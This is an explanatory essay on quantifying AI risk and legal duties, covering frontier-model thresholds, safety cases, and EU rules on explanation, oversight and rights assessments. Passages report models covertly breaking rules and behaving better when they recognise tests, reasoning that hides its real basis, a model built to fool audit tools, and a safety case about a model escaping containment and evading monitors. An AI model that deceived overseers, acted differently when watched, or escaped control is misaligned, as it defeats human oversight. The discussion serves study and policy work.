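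A measured safety improvement can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model that K3.1 Pro replaced had scored 33%.

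The company could truthfully report that the model now fails twice as many hacking tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. A critic could reply that this reversed only about a sixth of the increase in score since the previous model. The test shows that the filtering worked, but it can't establish whether the filtering was enough, because nobody has determined whether 81%, 33% or some other score is safe.

### Harmful outputs and safeguards

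A developer can also send a model dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils. If it fulfils 2 of 1,000, the rate is 0.2%, which sounds low. But if a persistent user sends 1,000 requests, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.998^1,000 ≈ 86%

A threshold for harmful outputs needs to specify how many attempts an attacker gets. A developer could reduce the number of attempts by suspending accounts after a few dangerous requests, but this would not change the rate of harmful outputs per request.

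Besides suspensions, safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Developers can measure the share of attacks a classifier stops or how many hours skilled testers need to get past it. With strong enough safeguards, a company can justify releasing a model that exceeds its capability threshold.

These tests cover safeguards only as they were at the time of testing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Even a classifier with an excellent test score gives no protection on traffic it doesn't screen, so an auditor should check both how well it works and how much of the real traffic passes through it.

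### The probability of a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specified conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

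Both numbers describe severity. The law doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe has to be before the risk is "material", so two companies could agree that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year but disagree about whether the definition covers that risk. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

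Estimating the probability means multiplying several uncertain numbers. Suppose ten people a year would try to use a model for a biological attack, one in 100 would get past the safeguards, and one in 20 of those would then succeed. The expected number of attacks is

10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year

or one every 200 years. If each of the three inputs could be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from one attack in 200,000 years to five a year. Experience would narrow this range slowly. By the rule of three, a year without an attack shows only that the rate is below about three a year.

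Companies tend to describe risk in words rather than probabilities. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. An auditor can't check such a rating without knowing which probabilities count as low.

The report also separates absolute risk from marginal risk, the risk a model adds given that competitors' models exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the inclusion of both. Marginal risk alone would be a poor threshold, because if ten developers released equally dangerous models, each could correctly report that its model added little to the danger from the other nine.

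The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to write down their criteria for accepting risk but lets them choose the numbers. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers can also use other quantities, such as risk estimates. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the signatory can set other acceptance criteria and explain why.

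The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors and changes, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. Regulators can therefore check whether a company has broken the code by releasing a model whose risks exceed the company's own limit, but the company can still choose a lenient limit.

A signatory must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these duties in detail. An auditor can easily verify that someone holds each role, but will find it harder to judge whether the limits those people enforce are strict enough.

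### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different quantity, perplexity, for limiting the most capable models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt it as a shared measure to inform safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

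Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities q₁ to q_n, then

loss = −(ln q₁ + … + ln q_n) / n, and perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4 and the loss is ln 4, about 1.39. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

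OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began resolving open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next jump in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

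The proposal answers some of the objections to compute and benchmarks. A more compute-efficient training method would still show up as a lower loss. Loss also keeps falling after a benchmark has reached its ceiling, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) agrees that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The capability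 scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Barring models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

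Kaplan's loss measure has a second drawback, which is that developers can change the result by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation. This is a bigger problem for a limit than for a benchmark, where cheating means making a model look better. A company can stay within a loss limit by making its model look worse, which is easy to do, for example by training on less of the kind of code used in the test.

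The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on how much progress they could still make. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at their frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

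Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because each one measures it on its own code and the result depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

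*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% on each question, so it gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.82. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95% on nine questions and 10% on the other, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.32.

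Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one of several triggers. Pachocki's proposal is closer to the latter, since the "common limits" would draw on loss and other measurements. Either way, an outside body would need to run every company's model on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post calls for both independent testers and evaluators inside the companies.

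Setting a safety threshold on perplexity would also require deciding which value is too low. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Perplexity can show that a model has surpassed its predecessors, but not what the model will be able to do.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that meeting it requires both that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research.

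Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. At 1.97, "not yet" is literally correct, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how close the speed-up was to the threshold.

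On November 10 the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document dated the day before concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing concerns the company's future progress and the earlier document concerns a single model.

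Five days before the announcement, METR had published its own estimate, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the factor was 1.4.

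The estimate depends on the baseline. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the factor is 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and a normal year would have brought 13 points, the factor is about 1.5. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been a slow period for Anthropic.

The second condition also takes judgement. The rate had risen to 1.9 times its former level, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its former level. That falls short if the policy requires AI to have doubled the pace by itself, but Anthropic was very close if the policy requires a doubled pace that is mostly due to AI. Asking staff doesn't help much. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times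 faster at their own work, but finishing one step faster may just mean waiting longer for the next.

Outsiders can't settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors go faster. That concern is real for a threshold meant to detect dangerously fast progress, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. Outsiders can only partly check even the index, because it includes internal models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest of these were added.

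METR's access at least led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

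A threshold that counts expected progress has a clear safety advantage, because waiting for observed progress means waiting until the faster models exist. However, no auditor can verify an expectation when the company states it. Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check by recording each one with a date, a number and a range, and letting an evaluator compare them with later results.

### Safety cases

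A company can make a safety case instead of relying on one number, as Waymo does before it releases its driverless cars. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For example, a company might claim that its staff can use a new model without a serious risk of the model escaping from the company's computers, and support this with three smaller claims.

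| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The model can't get past its containment | Skilled testers tried to break out and failed |
| 2. Monitors would notice an attempt | The monitors caught attempts that testers had planted |
| 3. Staff could then stop the model in time | Timed drills |

The main claim holds if the first supporting claim is true, or if both the second and the third are. Each piece of evidence can have its own threshold. For example, OpenAI reports that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor can time this, but must also ask how long it would take someone to give the order.

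This approach suits general-purpose models because the argument can cover a particular model, use and set of safeguards. It also lets a reviewer see which assumption to challenge. But no test measures how much confidence the whole argument deserves, so the reviewer must still judge that.

Suppose the company is 90% confident in each of the first two claims and 95% confident in the third. The probability that the second and third are both true is then 85.5%. If these are independent of the first claim, the chance that the whole argument fails is about 1.5% (10% × 14.5%). If anything that defeats the containment would also defeat the monitors, the chance is 10%. The same evidence can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about seven, depending on which assumption the company makes, and the three starting percentages are also matters of judgement.

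In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

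METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If the review had been due on release day, METR would not have had that evidence and might have had to reject a conclusion it now considers correct.

A company can make its safety case easier to check by stating in advance which findings would invalidate it, such as a tester escaping containment or a monitor missing more than one planted attempt in 100. Reviewers could then check for those findings, even if they disagreed about how confident to be in the rest of the case.

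## Objectives that have no clear quantity

Laws protect dignity, informed choice, effective human oversight and other things that have no agreed unit. If a care home leaves a resident to talk to a machine, no later figure will show how much dignity the resident lost, unlike a company's forecast about the pace of AI research, which can at least be tested against later data. These legal duties are hard to measure for different reasons.

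| Why the duty resists measurement | Example | Closest metric |
|---|---|---|
| People dispute the concept | The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques | Change in people's choices in a randomised trial |
| Metrics exist, but nobody knows whether they track the aim | The AI Act's rules on explanation and human oversight | How well people can predict the model; how often they overrule it |
| Nobody has authority to set the level | The EU's duty to report errors in automated content moderation | Share of illegal posts missed and of lawful posts removed |
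| The event is unprecedented | The EU code's duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model | How often the model evades oversight in staged tests |
| The law requires judgement of the individual case | The right to have search results about oneself removed | Share of refusals that regulators uphold |

### Where the closest metric fails

Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. Suppose a bank runs a randomised trial in which 10% of customers who use its ordinary website take out an expensive loan, compared with 16% of those who talk to its chatbot. The chatbot has raised uptake by 6 percentage points, but it may have done so by explaining the loan well or by inventing a deadline. The trial measures influence, and someone still has to decide which kinds are improper.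 An auditor could search the transcripts for false deadlines, but the chatbot might use a trick the auditor isn't looking for.

Dignity is even harder to measure. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) includes a voice assistant for older people among its case studies. The provider of such an assistant could ask users whether they feel respected. But a lonely user might give top marks to an assistant that imitates a friend. People disagree about whether this imitation is kind or insulting, and a larger survey would not settle the disagreement.

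Errors in content moderation are easy to count, but it is hard to decide how many to accept. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but sets no maximum error rate. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 are illegal. A strict filter catches 90% of the illegal posts and wrongly removes 1% of the lawful ones, while a lenient filter catches 70% and wrongly removes 0.1%. The strict filter leaves up 1,000 illegal posts and removes 9,900 lawful ones. The lenient filter leaves up 3,000 and removes 990. Choosing between them means deciding how much lawful speech the public should lose to be rid of 2,000 more illegal posts. Engineers can calculate all four numbers but have no mandate to make that decision, which the platform still makes whenever it adjusts the filter.

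The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists loss of human control among the risks that its signatories must assess. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so developers count warning signs in staged tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Anti-scheming training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Even a perfectly measured rate would not give the probability of losing control, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often small deceptions lead to disaster.

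Under the GDPR, a person can ask a search engine to remove links to an article about an old conviction. The company must weigh that person's privacy against the public's interest, which might depend on whether the person is now running for office. The company could report that regulators upheld 98% of the refusals they reviewed. Each person it refused is still entitled to a correct decision, and the 98% doesn't show whether they got one. European judges assess indirect discrimination case by case for a similar reason.

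### Experiments on explanations

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, largely so they can challenge mistakes. Engineers have proposed several metrics for explanations, but experiments suggest that explanations can score well on these metrics without making people better at challenging mistakes.

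One of these metrics is fidelity, which measures how often a simple stand-in, such as a short list of rules, agrees with the complex model it approximates. If they agree on 95% of 1,000 loan applications, the stand-in disagrees with the model on 50. Those 50 applicants would receive explanations of decisions the bank did not make.

A dishonest company can also fool explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) attacked two popular tools that slightly alter a person's record many times and measure how the model's answer changes. Many of the altered records look unlike any real person's. They built a model that detected these artificial records and gave them harmless answers, but based its decisions about real people on race. The tools then attributed the model's decisions to irrelevant inputs.

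Another common metric is how well people can predict a model's output after seeing how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 participants who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the formula of the two-input model predicted its output best. But seeing a formula made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The visible formula therefore scored better on this metric, even though a refused applicant most needs an explanation that helps people catch the model's mistakes.

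Language models can write their own explanations, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Later models may do better, but a fluent explanation is not enough to show how a model reached its answer.

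A test closer to the aim of Article 86 would give people correct and incorrect decisions, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of the incorrect ones they challenge. This costs more than computing a fidelity score and needs cases whose right answer is known. It also needs participants who resemble the people affected, because someone refused a loan last week may read the bank's letter quite differently from a paid volunteer.

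### Experiments on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop the system. An employer can easily show that a person approves every decision. How often that person overrules the system, the obvious next metric, can be almost meaningless. In an invented example, two offices each review 1,000 decisions, and in each office the system gets 50 of them wrong.

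| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right decisions overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 90 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%. The reviewers in office 1 removed more than half of the errors, while those in office 2 left the public worse off than the system alone would have.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed how strongly a machine's suggestions can affect experts. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from what they presented as an AI system, and had secretly made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it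 was wrong. Even a hospital that relied on its most experienced radiologists to catch the system's mistakes would have missed more than half of them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, where the law most often requires human oversight, so an organisation can't assume that a reviewer improves accuracy. Oversight can still be useful for other reasons, since an applicant may want somebody who can listen to an unusual story and take responsibility for the result.

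The best available metric for human oversight is probably the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, reported with the share of correct decisions they overturn. Airport security uses a similar test when it inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. Reviewers may behave differently when they expect planted errors, and those errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A good catch rate also has little value if managers discourage staff from overruling the machine, so the auditor should check what happened after each catch.

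### Impact assessments for fundamental rights

EU law relies mainly on documented judgement for rights that nobody can measure directly. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

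FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed providers, users and experts and found that many of them do not know how to assess these risks systematically. BioDiritto's summary of the FRA report adds that existing assessments focus on data protection, technical matters and discrimination rather than other rights.

The duty applies from December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published a draft questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27 on November 16, 2026, and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. It also invited organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, organisations will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

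A fuller method appeared in May 2026, when the Commission's research department issued a note, prepared by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, for scientists seeking EU money for projects that use AI. The note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), creates no obligations and is marked as not constituting "official EU guidance". It may still have some influence. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, points out that under the note's checklist, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment when a proposal lacks one. Rijo adds that the note's sources date from early 2024, so it leaves out the postponement of the AI Act's duties.

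The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, without numerical scores or an average across rights. Each rating comes from four judgements: how probable the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how grave it would be and how much effort it would take to undo. Mantelero also led the group that developed an earlier model for the Catalan data protection authority. That model defines the levels like this.

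| | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely | Few of the people identified | Minor | Easy, such as correcting a form |
| Medium | Possible | Some | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra cost or stress |
| High | Likely | Most | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as economic loss |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all | Serious or irreversible | Impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

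The assessor looks up probability and exposure in a four-by-four grid to get the likelihood, then combines gravity and effort in the same way to get the severity. A final grid combines likelihood and severity into one risk level for that right. After choosing measures to reduce the risk, the assessor repeats the process to find the remaining risk. Mantelero told APDCAT, the Catalan authority, that the group chose four levels because people offered three or five tend to pick the middle one.

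The legal objection to averaging is that each right protects something different, so respecting one does not compensate anybody for losing another. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression, and its overall impact is not medium. A competing interest can still justify an intrusion. In one of their cases, the assessors accepted some loss of privacy because of the benefit to education. But assessors weigh such interests after rating each right separately, so a reader can see what the organisation sacrificed.

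Adding the ratings together also raises a mathematical problem, because the comparison between systems depends on how the levels are coded. If an analyst codes the four levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a system rated low for one right and very high for another scores 1 + 4 = 5, and a system rated medium and high also scores 2 + 3 = 5. With codes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keep the same order, the scores become 9 and 6. The words "low" and "very high" don't determine which codes are correct. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already rejected both numerical values and a composite index.

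### A short assessment

Suppose the bank in the lending example wants to use this method to assess its model, which reads applicants' bank statements. For simplicity, assume that the two ratings in each pair match and that the bank's grids give matching ratings the same level.

| | Data protection | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: loan officers routinely read payments to clinics and churches | Medium: the gap in approvals may include unjustified refusals |
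| Exposure | High: most applicants send statements | Medium: group B is half of the applicants |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | High: the payments reveal health and religion | Medium: a refusal can delay buying a car |
| Effort to undo | High: a leak could cost somebody a job | Medium: the applicant can try elsewhere, at some cost |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Medium** |
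| **Overall risk** | **High** | **Medium** |

The bank then installs software that deletes the names of payees before anyone sees the statements. The software misses a few names, so some risk remains, but probability and exposure both fall to low. A leak would be as serious as before. The remaining risk therefore has a low likelihood and a high severity, and its overall rating depends on the grid. If the grid takes the higher of the two levels, the risk is still high and the software appears to have achieved nothing. If the grid takes the midpoint, the risk is medium. Mantelero and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessors use many different grids, so an organisation needs to choose its own before it rates any risks.

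The exposure rating has a similar weakness. Group B makes up half of all applicants, which counts as medium exposure. But the definition also allows assessors to treat group B itself as the population at risk of discrimination, in which case almost all of it is exposed and the rating becomes very high.

An auditor could check that the bank rated every relevant right, gave reasons and applied its grid correctly. But the ratings would probably fail ICAEW's test for usable criteria, because two careful teams could reach different levels and both claim to have followed the method. Mantelero accepts that the result "will always depend on the skill and judgment of the expert". The bank could narrow the disagreement by stating, for instance, that a "likely" harm is one it expects in more than one year out of ten. This wouldn't conflict with the case against averaging, which is about adding up different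 rights. Probability and exposure, unlike gravity, can often be estimated from records.

In the Catalan trials, experienced staff completed a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. That shows that the assessment is practical for organisations, but not that another team would have reached the same ratings. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en xarxa, the network of data protection officers that developed the model, combines the model with a data protection assessment. The part on fundamental rights takes up only the last five of the template's 64 pages.

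In October 2026 the Catalan authority released a free program that makes the forms easier to fill in by walking users through the ratings and recalculating the remaining risk, as Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. ECNL, a group that supports civil society organisations, describes the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist as "strong and inherently dangerous" in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025). The danger is greater because Article 27 sets no level of risk at which an organisation must hold back, so a bank could record a high remaining risk, notify the authority and still switch the system on.

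### Participation, appeal and review

People affected by a system can often name harms that its designers have missed. Older users of a voice assistant might worry less about their data than about losing the weekly visit it replaces. But Article 27 doesn't oblige organisations to consult them, and Mantelero's 2024 paper criticises the Act's provisions on participation as weak. An auditor can check whether a consultation took place and whether anything changed afterwards. A full attendance list is weak evidence that residents had any influence if the council consulted them after signing the contract.

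An appeal lets a person put the facts of their case to somebody who can change the result, as duties of individual judgement require. For certain important decisions that are fully automated, the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Auditors can measure how long appeals take and how many succeed, but those figures describe only the people who appealed. Suppose a bank turns down 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 1,000 appeal and 12 win, the success rate is 60%, but 88 people still have a wrong refusal. A fall in appeals the next year could mean that the model has improved or that applicants have given up. The bank could find out by having someone review a random sample of unappealed refusals.

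### The dispute over quantifying

Some critics would object to more metrics for any of these duties. Their oldest complaint is that people start to pursue the metric and forget what it was for. For example, the government told English emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe how some patients then had to wait outside in ambulances until a hospital was confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when they came in. Yet the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by mid-2004. Gaming may explain part of that fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

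Defenders of metrics can also cite this case, because the target probably helped many patients even though it distorted behaviour. Waiting time is close to what patients care about, whereas most of the machine-learning metrics in this section are further from their objectives. A target for override rates would encourage staff to overturn decisions at random, and the experiment with apartment prices suggests that a target for predictability could make people worse at catching mistakes. Before setting a target, a regulator should have evidence that improving the metric also improves the objective it stands for.

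A second complaint is that using metrics leaves political choices to engineers. This is true of the moderation filter, where a software setting determines how much lawful speech is removed. But leaving the duty unmeasured wouldn't return the choice to the public, because the filter would still have a setting and fewer people would know what it was. The better remedy is to publish the options and let someone with a mandate choose, as Yaghini and colleagues propose for privacy and fairness limits. Publishing a metric also lets opponents criticise it. Outside researchers could criticise Meta's housing formula for ignoring the size of advertisements only because the settlement had made the formula public.

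Defenders also argue that authorities rarely enforce a duty they can't measure, but the record is mixed. Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care, which critics called vague, before anyone could enforce it. US lenders, however, tested their models for decades because of regulators' examinations, even without an official threshold. New York City has an exact formula for hiring tools but little enforcement. Whether an authority has access and uses it seems to matter more than whether the law contains a number.

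The most serious charge is that companies use technical measures to escape regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) adapt a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 when writing about file-sharing networks. Some technologies help a company avoid existing law, by making a breach harder to detect or achieving the same effect through conduct the law doesn't cover. Others help change future law in the company's favour.

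Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance are encryption, synthetic data and federated learning, which trains a model on data kept on many separate devices. Companies present all three as protecting people. But a messaging company that can't read its users' messages also saves the cost of answering subpoenas and moderating content, and a company that trains on synthetic data may argue that rules on personal data and consent no longer apply. In a consultation on the AI Act, Google argued that giving priority to privacy technologies would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to give authorities direct access to datasets, which would make privacy a reason to weaken checks on datasets.

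Encryption is no less secure when a company adopts it for business reasons, and Yew and Judge don't claim that these technologies fail to protect anyone. But it is useful to ask whether a technique removes the harm or only moves the activity outside a legal definition. A company could use k-anonymity, a quantitative standard, to leave the GDPR's scope without removing the risk of singling people out. It took a stricter mathematical definition to expose this problem.

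Yew and Judge's main example for changes to future law is the argument that the science of evaluating AI is too young. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about a California bill that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI had told the US government to concentrate on developing evaluation practices. Yew and Judge argue that such appeals to science favour voluntary commitments and let the industry judge its own safety. The companies had a point about the science, since a law that fixed a pass mark on a 2023 benchmark would be useless by now. But the same immaturity strengthens the case for laws that require companies to keep records, report incidents and admit outside testers, because evaluators need that evidence to develop better tests.
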